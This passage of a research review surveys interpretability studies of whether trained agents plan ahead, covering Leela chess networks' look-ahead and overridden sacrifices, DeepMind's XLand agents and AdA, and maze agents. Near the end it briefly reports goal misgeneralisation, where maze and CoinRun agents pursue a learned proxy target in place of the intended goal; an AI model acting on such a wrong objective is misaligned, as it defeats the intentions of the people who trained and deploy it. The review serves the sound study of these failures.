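The weak network is also an imperfect test of whether a puzzle requires look-ahead. Leela's main network has about 280 times as many weights, so it could have learned many more heuristics, including some for recognising sacrifices. Those heuristics could be enough to solve a puzzle that the weak network fails, without look-ahead.

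The opponent's move also has little direct effect, which is puzzling because a human who works out a line has to consider the reply. Cruz found no type of puzzle where patching the target square of the second or fourth move had much effect, unless one of the player's moves used the same square. Probes could still predict the opponent's moves well, so the network does contain this information. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles are mostly obvious, and that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. The second explanation is convincing, though it may not be complete. This kind of patching detects only information that supports the winning move, and if the network no longer represented the best defence, it would rate the attack at least as highly as before.

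Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or only performs sophisticated pattern matching. In the main example, the network might have learned a pattern such as "a knight can reach g6, a pawn must capture it, and a rook can reach the h-file". Checking this pattern requires information from h4, so corrupting h4 would make the network less likely to choose the knight move. A head that carries this information to g6 would look as if it were moving information from a future move back to the current one. A probe might also predict the rook move, because that move is part of the pattern.

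The network probably does not store a separate pattern for every tactic, because the same head connects the first and third moves in many different puzzles, wherever on the board they take place, and the importance of each piece-movement head depends on which piece will move. A network that combines such general parts does more than match whole positions to memorised ones, but it could still recognise a broad family of patterns without working out a new line step by step.

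How much the pattern-matching objection matters depends on how look-ahead is defined. A learned pattern counts as look-ahead if it includes the rook's next move, however the network obtained it, but not if it only registers which squares the rook can reach now. The probe's high accuracy favours the view that the pattern includes the next move, since a rook can usually reach several squares and the probe identifies the one it will go to. Pattern matching is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that the network searches than to the claim that it looks ahead.

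The experiments also did not test whether the network follows a new plan written into its activations, which was an important test in Sokoban. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz made the network represent a different third move to see whether it would choose a first move that prepares for it. Their interventions mostly remove support for a line the network already favours. By the definition of Taufeeque and colleagues, the network has a plan that a simple model can read, but the evidence that editing this plan redirects its play is incomplete.

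Nobody has explained how the network finds the third move. Attention head L12H12 passes on information about it, but earlier layers must have identified the right square. How they do this is hard to trace because a separate module adjusts every head's attention entries based on the whole position.

### Evidence from other chess networks

A newer and larger Leela network, BT4, shows similar signs of looking ahead. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated each of BT4's layers with a large set of *features*, only 30 of which are active at any square. Many of these have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". The researchers then switched features off one at a time to see which ones support a given move.

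They applied this to a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook checkmate on h4. While the network was choosing the knight move, features for a rook attack were active at h4, and a feature in one of the last layers passed this information to g6. This agrees with the earlier findings, and the researchers did not have to choose in advance which squares to examine. But the result comes from a single position, and the features only approximate what the network computes.

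Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in each position. Of the features that mattered most for either move, only about 7% mattered for both. They describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves, which would fit Cruz's result. But they point out that it also fits the design of the output, which scores each move from its start and end squares. This design alone could lead two moves to use separate features, even if the network didn't represent what happens after either of them.

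BT4's accuracy without search is 97.0% on mate-in-two puzzles and 70.7% on mate-in-five puzzles. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides, while Cruz found only faint traces of look-ahead at the seventh move in the older network. BT4 may look further ahead than that network, but it could also recognise a promising first move without representing the whole line.

BT4 can also miss a much simpler win. In one position, it gives a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that checkmates immediately and 35.8% to a pawn capture that does not. An algorithm that checked every legal move for checkmate would never make this mistake, so the network's choices don't come from exhaustive search, even to a depth of one move.

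Studies of two other chess transformers have found tactical knowledge, which is weaker evidence of look-ahead. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features for forks and pins in a network called MAIA-3 that activate most strongly on the squares involved. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that the layers that matter most for knight forks lie deeper at higher skill levels. A fork is useful because of the capture that follows, but a network can recognise one from the current board, so neither result requires information about future moves.

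The network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) is a more interesting candidate. It learned from positions in ten million human games, using evaluations from Stockfish, a chess engine that relies heavily on search. The network plays at a high level without search, and the paper rules out memorisation because the network also plays well in new positions. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network may look ahead internally, since it resembles Leela's in design and strength. They did not test this, and strong play in new positions could also come from heuristics that generalise well.

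## When is the chess network's look-ahead overridden?

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela's network solves, so they could not have found cases where it looks ahead correctly and then plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the winning move often ranks first in the middle layers but falls behind another move before the output. In a much-revised version from late 2026, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they attribute many of these failures to a shift towards safe play in the later layers.

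### Reading a move from every layer

The network normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer. Researchers can read them after any layer with the *logit lens*, which passes that layer's activations directly to the output stage. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* applies this technique to another chess network, MAIA-3.

In Leela's network, each layer adds its own contribution to the activations it receives and rescales the sum. In simplified form,

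$$h' = \mathrm{Norm}(\alpha h + g(h)),$$

where h is the incoming activations, g(h) the layer's contribution and α a constant. To read the move choice after layer 6, for example, Sandmann and colleagues set g(h) to zero in all later layers, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the network's usual output stage. They number the 15 layers from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the last but one.

The policies from all the layers then played each other. Their ratings rose from 609 after layer 0 to 993 after layer 5, but only to 1,117 by layer 11. The last three layers added another 1,151 points. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%.

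Playing strength rises fairly steadily across the layers, but the ranking of moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. This may be partly due to the method, because training fitted the output stage only to the last layer's activations.

### Forgotten puzzles

The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. In some of the puzzles it failed, the correct move ranked first after an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and also found them in four other Leela networks.

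To study forgotten puzzles more closely, they filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues. They kept those where the correct first move was the top choice after some earlier layer but not at the output. The full network also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the game reached them. This left 8,648 puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, where the player temporarily loses material. In 68.3%, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that is not a capture, check or sacrifice.

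In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check. White's king can take the queen, but Black can then force checkmate. Any other first move leaves Black behind by the equivalent of at least four pawns. The table shows the probability of each of four moves, in percent, at different points in the network.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
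|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 45.7 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes on h2 (loses) | 23.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen retreats to c8 (loses) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen retreats to d7 (loses) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

The high probability of the winning move after layer 0 probably has nothing to do with the checkmate, because four queen captures share 98% of the probability at that point and three of them lose. At layer 12, the winning capture rises to 88% and the capture on h2 falls to almost zero. Look-ahead may have separated the winning sacrifice from the losing one here, since this layer contains L12H12, the attention head that passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. At layer 14, the network's top choice is to retreat the queen.

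After the queen captures on f1, the network's value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning. After the retreat to c8, it gives Black a 98.9% chance of losing. But before Black moves, it also gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing. Forgotten puzzles in general show the same pattern to a lesser degree, with an average predicted chance of winning of 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. So although the network contains information about the winning line, neither of its outputs reflects the win until the first move is played.

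### Is the look-ahead still there?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect on the odds of the correct first move. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, zeroing the one attention entry in L12H12 between the two moves did more damage than zeroing the other 4,095. In the queen puzzle, zeroing that entry reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore still supported the sacrifice at the output, but too weakly for the network to choose it.

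A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may be because the third moves in those puzzles are harder to guess.

These tests don't show that look-ahead put the correct move on top. As the queen puzzle illustrates, an early layer can favour the right capture because it favours captures in general. The researchers therefore also estimated how often the move's lead depended on look-ahead. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test this way.

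In 2,068 of those puzzles, the correct move also still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the L12H12 entry displaced it from first place in 29.9% of them, while removing all the head's other entries did so in 9.8%. A second head, L13H3, which Cruz had linked to look-ahead, partly compensates for the loss. Removing the corresponding entries in both heads displaced the correct move in 44.4% of cases, compared with 7.5% for a similar control. These effects are lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. The results show that the network does override solutions that depend on look-ahead, but many of the 8,648 puzzles may not be examples of this.

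### A late shift towards safe play

The proposed cause is a *safety prior*, a learned tendency to prefer moves that are usually safe. To look for it, Sandmann and colleagues used the terms of a hand-written evaluation function from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. These terms rate properties of a position, such as how safe the king is. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m,$$

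where π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m after that layer, and Δc_m is how much the move changes property c. Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 points and 25% to one that reduces it by 40. Its score for king safety is then 15 − 10 = 5.

These scores were averaged over 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, which create threats or expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats.

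This shift could accompany the failures without causing them, so the researchers tried to reverse it by *steering*, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations. For each property, they calculated which change to a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's score for that property. They averaged these changes over ordinary positions to get a single direction, then added or subtracted it at all 64 squares.

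The most effective intervention was steering at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It raised the solve rate on the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles that had not been used to choose the steering strength. Over the whole general set, the best strength solved 519 puzzles that the unsteered network failed and failed 129 that it solved, about one lost for every four gained. The same setting solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, but the unsteered network fails every puzzle in that set, so only the general set can show the harm from steering. Even the general set's ratio may be too favourable, since sacrifices work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games.

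Steering may also work simply because it makes captures, checks and sacrifices more likely. The solution starts with one of these moves in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so anything that favors them should recover some of those puzzles. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore moves that a layer had already ranked first.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well each Stockfish term distinguishes these types of move from others. Terms that distinguished them better were also somewhat better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety-related terms worked better than this relationship predicts. A general push towards forcing moves therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

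The best evidence that the override happens late comes from steering at layer 2, which worked nearly as well. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer.

### Would training have rewarded the mistake?

Leela's policy was trained to match the results of a search, so it might have rejected the sacrifices because that search would have rejected them too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had generated the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The training target would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in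 training.

The researchers infer that the network learned a preference that makes sense in its training positions but also carries over to rare positions where it does harm. A comparison of the last two layers shows how training could produce this. The table gives the average training loss, which is lower when a policy is closer to the search result.

| Puzzles | After layer 13 | At the output |
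|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| Forgotten | 1.72 | 2.22 |

The final layer lowers the loss on solved puzzles by almost exactly as much as it raises the loss on forgotten ones. If training contained more positions like the solved puzzles than the forgotten ones, it would keep the final layer's changes despite the occasional bad result. The contrast is partly a result of the researchers sorting the puzzles by whether the final output was right. They also did not trace the preference back to particular training games, so this explanation is plausible but the evidence for it is indirect.

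Search corrects most of the mistakes. Leela finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searches with a budget of eight positions, and in 99.1% with 2,048. If it takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead, it finds the correct move in 75.3% with eight positions. The override thus makes the search less efficient but rarely prevents it from finding the solution, at least with a large budget.

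### From mechanism to behaviour

In the queen puzzle, the network retreats its queen despite having look-ahead information that suggests sacrificing it. The network's move therefore can't be reliably predicted from its look-ahead information alone, and the retreat doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead. Even an ablation with a clear effect only shows that a mechanism contributes to a move's score, and other contributions can outweigh it.

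Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan by what an agent would do in a hypothetical later state. This definition gives a mixed answer on whether the network has a plan here. The probe often predicts the right follow-up to the sacrifice, and the network would play that follow-up if it reached that position. But the network does not choose the sacrifice, so it never reaches the position by its own play, even though it has computed part of the line.

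In the Sokoban network, the link between plan and move is more direct, which may be why the box plan predicts behaviour better. But an unlabelled channel could still override the plan in unusual levels, and tests on levels where the agent succeeds would be unlikely to reveal this.

The evidence that solutions disappear is stronger than the evidence that a preference for safety explains it. Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on a single network, although forgotten puzzles also occur in others. Stockfish's terms only approximate what the network represents, and they rate only the position immediately after a move, so a sacrifice that forces checkmate can be rated unsafe. The feed-forward part of the last layer, which processes each square separately, appears to play the main role in the preference, but the researchers don't explain how it lowers the score of a sacrifice, or why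 it does so in some winning positions and not in others.

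## What is known about the insides of agents trained in XLand?

XLand is a collection of simulated 3D games that DeepMind built to train more general agents. The terrain, the goals and the other players change from game to game, whereas Sokoban and chess each have one set of rules and one kind of goal. If variety favours planners, as the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues suggests, agents trained in XLand should be among the most likely to plan, but nobody appears to have tested them for plans. The researchers who trained the first of these agents examined its activations, but they looked almost entirely for facts about the present.

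### Worlds, goals and other players

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a world, a goal for each player and the policies that control the other players. A program builds the world from flat tiles and ramps, then adds movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Even a world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. The agent sees only a small first-person camera image, so unlike the Sokoban agent, it never sees the whole world at once.

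Goals consist of *predicates*, which are statements that one thing is or isn't near, on, holding or seeing another, such as "I am holding a purple sphere". A goal has up to three options, each with up to three predicates. For example, the agent might have to either hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or keep an opponent in view. The agent earns one point for every step at which all the predicates of at least one option are true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of game time. The agent receives its own goal as an input but not the goals of the other players, and its policy never receives the reward.

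Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training process filters them. It runs the agent ten times on each proposed task, then does the same with a policy that acts at random. It keeps the task only if the agent rarely scores highly but usually beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once with different thresholds for this filter, and periodically replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. The distribution of training tasks therefore kept changing as the agents improved.

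Training ran through five generations of agents. Each generation after the first spent its first four billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation, which also became a co-player. The first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games in total. The fifth generation alone trained for at least 120 billion steps, or about 500 years of game time.

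Despite the variety of games, an agent trained from scratch without the filter and the reward for undoing goals learned nothing useful. In a later stage of training, removing only the filter lowered the score on the hardest tenth of games by about 65%.

### What the agent did on unfamiliar tasks

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players, making 11,746 tasks. It earned some reward in every task that a human could solve, but this is a low bar because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. On a stricter measure, the agent reached at least 82% of a reference score in nine out of ten games. The reference score came from the best agents the researchers had trained, so this result doesn't show how close the agent was to perfect play.

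The agent also faced 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and earned reward in 36 of them. In one puzzle, it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it happened on a correct arrangement, with the purple cube in the middle, and stopped.

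This is trial and error, which requires very little look-ahead. An agent that shuffles objects when it has no better option, and stops when it recognises success, would behave the same way. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this could be a general fallback for when the agent can't solve a task directly.

Another case looks more like planning. The agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor, in a world without ramps. It threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. The agent may have been trying to build a ramp, or it may have recognised one after making it by accident. The researchers mention that the throwing could be just a heuristic. The agent never earned any reward on a similar hand-designed task that required using objects to climb to a higher floor, so it could not do this reliably.

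The agent's failures are just as hard to interpret. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and could not get out. It may have failed to think ahead, but an agent that did think ahead might also have fallen in. The training worlds contained no places from which escape was impossible, so an agent that planned using what it had learned there would expect to be able to climb out.

### Structure that the designers built in

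The agent's network has parts that Stooke and colleagues designed around the logic of goals. The most important is the *goal-attention module*, or GOAT. At each step, the network works as follows:

1. A recurrent core, an LSTM with two layers, reads the camera image and information about what the agent is holding. It does not receive the goal.
2. A small network, the *predicate predictor*, uses the core's output to estimate which of the goal's predicates are true at that moment.
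3. GOAT combines the core's output, these estimates and the goal into a list of activations. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option separately, and estimates how much reward the agent would get by pursuing each.
4. It mixes the lists, giving most weight to the one with the highest estimate, and the policy chooses an action from the result.

If ĥ₀ is the list for the whole goal, ĥ₁, ĥ₂ and so on are the lists for the options, and v̂₀, v̂₁, v̂₂ and so on are the corresponding estimates of reward, the mixture is

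$$\hat h = \sum_i \alpha_i \hat h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\hat v_i/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{\hat v_j/0.1}}.$$

Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for the whole goal, 1.2 for the first option and 0.7 for the second. The first option gets about 88% of the weight, the whole goal 12% and the second option less than 1%, so the agent acts almost as if the first option were its only goal.

The design relies on the fact that, under optimal play, an agent that may satisfy either A or B can do at least as well as one that may only satisfy A. Extra terms in the training loss push the estimate for the whole goal up towards that of the best option. For goals with several options, the trained agent's estimates were consistent with this rule about 90% of the time.

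In one episode, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or by putting it near a yellow sphere, among other options. At first the agent could see the pyramid and the floor, and the module's estimate for the whole goal was closest to its estimate for the first option. After about 2.5 seconds, the agent saw a yellow sphere. The estimate for the second option rose sharply, and the agent brought the pyramid to the sphere instead.

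This somewhat resembles search, but the network compares the options listed in the goal, not sequences of actions. An estimate of the reward for bringing the pyramid to the sphere doesn't have to include a route to the sphere. The designers also built this comparison into the network, so it isn't evidence that varied training produced it.

The predicate predictor is a similar complication, because it was trained on the simulator's record of which predicates were true. The network was therefore trained directly to recognise whether its goal was satisfied, as well as to earn reward.

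When Stooke and colleagues trained an agent without the evolving population, its score on the hardest tenth of games fell. When they also replaced the GOAT architecture with a simpler one, the score fell by roughly another 30%. The simpler agent could still learn, so varied training can produce some competence without GOAT. Comparing the two agents' activations might have shown which representations came from the training and which from the architecture, but the researchers compared only scores.

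The design also limits where a plan could be. In the Sokoban network, the plan grows over several moves because the network stores it in its recurrent state. In the XLand agent, only the LSTM carries information from one step to the next, and it never receives the goal. It could store a map of the world, or even routes between places, and the agent's recent movements might give it some information about the goal. But the agent would mostly have to compute any plan for a particular goal afresh at every step, in the few layers after the LSTM.

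This arrangement probably helps the agent adapt when its goal changes. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as when they also reset its memory at that point. Stooke and colleagues attribute this to GOAT coming after the recurrent core, since the memory does not depend on the goal and so remains useful when the goal changes.

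### What the researchers decoded from the activations

To study the agent's representations, Stooke and colleagues recorded activations from the LSTM, the module that encodes the goal, and the output of GOAT at 180,000 moments in test episodes. For each of the three, they trained a *Kohonen network*, which summarises a large set of activations with a smaller set of typical examples, arranged on a flat map so that neighbours are similar. Each network used 900 examples. They then assigned each recorded moment to the example it most resembled.

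Next, they chose ten properties and checked whether moments with a given property clustered in particular parts of the map. They measured this with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the map's accuracy on moments that have the property and its accuracy on moments that don't. Guessing gives 50%, and they counted a property as represented if the balanced accuracy was at least 80%.

| Property | What it concerns | Result |
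|---|---|---|
| It is early in the episode | present | found in the LSTM and GOAT |
| The agent is holding an object | present | found in the LSTM and GOAT |
| The agent is in a rewarding state | present | found |
| It is in a rewarding state, and the relevant predicate estimates are correct | present | found |
| All the predicate estimates are correct | present | not found |
| One predicate must change before reward | distance from the goal | found in the goal encoding, less distinct in GOAT |
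| Several predicates must change before reward | distance from the goal | found in the goal encoding, less distinct in GOAT |
| The goal has one option | the task | found in the goal encoding only |
| The goal has several options | the task | found in the goal encoding only |
| The agent's estimate of future reward is high | expected reward | found |

None of these properties concerns a future action. Two of them concern how many facts still have to change before the agent earns reward, but not which action would change them. A high estimate of future reward does concern the future, but it doesn't indicate what the agent will do to earn that reward. It also comes from the agent's own value output, so one would expect to find it in the activations the network uses to compute that output.

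The agent represents being in a rewarding state, although it never receives the reward as an input and has to work this out from the image and the goal. Stooke and colleagues consider this significant, and it is an achievement. But the predicate predictor had been trained to tell which predicates hold, and a state is rewarding exactly when all the predicates of some option hold. The finding therefore confirms that the predictor's training worked, and is weaker evidence of what reward and variety would have produced without it.

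They also conclude that the agent's understanding is focused on the option it is pursuing, because they could not decode whether all the predicate estimates were correct. That conclusion seems too strong. To represent whether all its estimates were correct, the network would need to detect when one was wrong, and it could then probably have corrected it.

The contrast with Sokoban comes from the labels. Bush and colleagues labelled each square with what the agent later did there, whereas Stooke and colleagues labelled each moment with what was true at the time. Stooke and colleagues also did not edit any activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

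A Kohonen network is poorly suited to finding a plan because it groups activations by overall similarity, without using the labels, and so mainly picks up the largest differences between them. A linear probe trained on the labels can find information that takes up only a small part of the activations. The XLand agent could therefore have had a plan that did not appear on these maps.

### AdA learns hidden rules

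*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, a later DeepMind agent trained in XLand 2.0, an extended version of XLand. The main addition is *production rules*, which make objects turn into other objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might appear. The rules differ from task to task, and the environment can hide some or all of them from the agent. With these rules, XLand 2.0 has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

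In each task, AdA gets one or more *trials* of 10 to 40 seconds. The world returns to its starting state after each one, but AdA keeps its memory of earlier trials. Its weights don't change during the task, so it learns only through its activations. AdA trained with one to six trials per task and was tested with up to 13.

In one test task, AdA had to hold a black cube, but the world contained none. One hidden rule created the cube when the right objects came together, and another destroyed objects AdA needed. In its first trials, AdA tried different combinations, sometimes ruining its chances. In later trials, it collected the right objects more directly. More trials improved its score on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players.

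This ability depended heavily on AdA's memory, a transformer that can attend to its stored activations from earlier steps. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size did much worse, but adding attention over its past activations recovered most of the difference. AdA's memory also receives the goal and any visible rules, so it could carry a plan for a particular goal from one step to the next, which the earlier agent's memory was poorly suited to do.

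Bauer and colleagues also varied the training tasks. Increasing the pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks raised the scores, more so for the larger of two networks. In another experiment, they replaced 4,000 worlds with a single empty room in which the objects could start in 5,000 arrangements. In the empty room, scores began to fall when the transformer was larger than 42 million weights, whereas with varied worlds they kept rising up to at least 75 million.

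This second result suggests that the kind of variety matters as well as the number of tasks. However, the agents in the two settings had first imitated different teachers, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the worlds. They also tested each group on its own kind of task. Most importantly, both experiments measured scores, and a higher score could come from planning, better memory, or a larger collection of learned reactions. Bauer and colleagues report no analysis of AdA's activations.

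AdA's training algorithm, Muesli, is also *model-based*. Along with its policy, the network learns a small recurrent model that predicts rewards, values and action probabilities for the current step and the next four. For the rewards, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\left(\hat r_i-r_{t+i}\right)^2,$$

where r̂ᵢ is the reward the model predicts for i steps ahead and r_{t+i} is the reward that actually followed. Similar terms train the other predictions. AdA acts 7.5 times per second, so four steps cover only about half a second. It doesn't search through the model's predictions before it acts, but training uses them to judge which actions are better than others.

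AdA is therefore not a model-free agent, so a probe that could read its actions half a second ahead might only be recovering information that it was explicitly trained to represent. A probe that predicted, for instance, which object AdA was going to fetch ten seconds later would be more interesting evidence of planning.

### Adapting to a rule and planning with it

AdA's quick learning is not the same as planning. An agent adapts to a hidden rule by finding out from experience how the environment works, whereas it plans from what it already knows. Suppose that a hidden rule turns a sphere and a cube into the pyramid that an agent needs. The agent could bring objects together at random, remember which pair worked, and go straight to that pair in the next trial. It would have adapted without working out more than its next action. An agent that could read all the rules from the start, however,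 might plan a full solution in its first trial without having to discover anything.

Tasks with visible rules are thus a better test of planning. AdA's training tasks contain chains of up to four rules, in which each rule produces something the next one needs. They also contain dead-end rules, which use up objects and can make the task impossible. When the rules are visible, a planner could start from the goal and work backwards to the objects it has. In the hardest hand-designed task of this kind, the agent has to combine eight objects using five rules, some more than once. AdA can solve this task, unlike the human players, although Bauer and colleagues think the humans failed because the objects were hard to handle.

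That is suggestive, but AdA might only have learned to react to one visible rule at a time, by bringing together the objects in that rule. To tell the difference, researchers could test AdA on new tasks where several visible rules apply at once and only one of them leads to the goal, after several more steps. They could then check whether AdA's activations in the first trial represent the later steps before it takes the first.

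Two other results suggest limits to how far ahead AdA plans. When an expert demonstrated the solution in the first trial, AdA could usually repeat it if the solution involved one or two rules. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. AdA also receives the number of trials it has left, but does not seem to use it. An agent that planned across trials might explore more at the start if it had eight trials than if it had only one, but AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical in the two cases. Bauer and colleagues point out that behaving the same way in both cases may be the best strategy in these tasks, or that their training may have discouraged sacrificing early reward. The similar scores don't rule out planning within a single trial.

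### Has anyone looked for plans in later agents?

XLand is not public, but other researchers have built open environments with similar aims. XLand-MiniGrid is a fast two-dimensional grid world with changing goals and production rules. Craftax is a survival game in which agents explore generated maps, gather materials and make tools. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a study that probes agents trained in either environment for plans. It is less clear whether anyone has done so for agents trained in Kinetix, which generates two-dimensional physics puzzles, or in the newest AI-generated worlds.

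The closest work is on other kinds of network. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) examines a six-layer transformer that learned to predict the behaviour of goal-directed agents in a grid world. The training data did not include the agents' subgoals, but linear probes could decode them from the transformer's activations. The probes' accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network.

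A subgoal is closer to a plan than anything the XLand analysis decoded, because it is what an agent is trying to do next. But the transformer had learned to predict the behaviour of others, and inferring their subgoals is a good way to do that. The probes show that it had partly identified those subgoals, but they don't show that it had worked out a sequence of actions of its own.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) is closer to AdA in subject, investigating how a transformer trained on varied planning tasks uses its memory to learn new ones without changing its weights. This could help explain how agents like AdA adapt, but the transformer was not trained in XLand or one of its open successors.

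The lack of such studies is not evidence that XLand agents don't plan. Researchers had to guess a suitable format before they could read the plan in the Sokoban network, even though its memory is laid out like the board. A plan would probably be harder to find in the first XLand agent, because its memory is a flat list of numbers with no such layout and the agent's camera view changes whenever it turns.

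XLand-MiniGrid would be an easier place to start. Its worlds are grids, so researchers could label each square with whether and how the agent will later cross it, much as they did in Sokoban. They could also label each object with whether the agent will pick it up, and each rule with whether the agent will trigger it. If probes could predict these labels from the agent's activations well before it acted, researchers could then edit those activations to see whether the agent fetched a different object.

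## What has been found in other agents trained on varied mazes and games?

If varied training reliably produces planners, many networks besides those for Sokoban and chess should contain plans. Researchers have looked inside several others, trained on generated mazes, unfamiliar street maps or long team games. The results are mixed, partly because some of the researchers were looking for goals instead of plans.

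### Moving the goal inside a maze agent

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained model-free agents to steer a mouse through generated mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and it was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes without loops. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

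The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 that are active where the cheese is. They overwrote these channels with activations from a different maze and checked the mouse's most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

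This is the maze equivalent of marking an empty square as a target inside the Sokoban network. It suggests that the network represents where to go at least partly separately from how to get there. But the edits only partly control where the agent goes. The researchers measured this control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also encode its position. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

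None of this tests whether the network plans a route. Mini and colleagues do not report probing for the squares the mouse is about to cross or editing a path. Some results hint that the network might plan, though. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of the mazes where it had to choose between cheese and corner. In a maze without loops, the correct turn at a fork can depend on walls many squares away, so the network probably uses information about distant walls. In one pair of mazes, the researchers kept the straight-line distances the same but made the walk to the cheese longer, and the mouse became far less likely to go for it.

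The evidence from the larger sample is less clear. In about 5,000 mazes, a statistical model predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, and with 81.9% accuracy when walking distance was left out. Walking distance may still matter, because it is closely correlated with straight-line distance, but the small drop means that the evidence for it rests mainly on a few examples.

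### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues had trained the maze agents to study *goal misgeneralisation*, the kind of failure shown earlier by the agent that heads for red objects instead of doors. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), used the same kind of training, with 100,000 generated levels.

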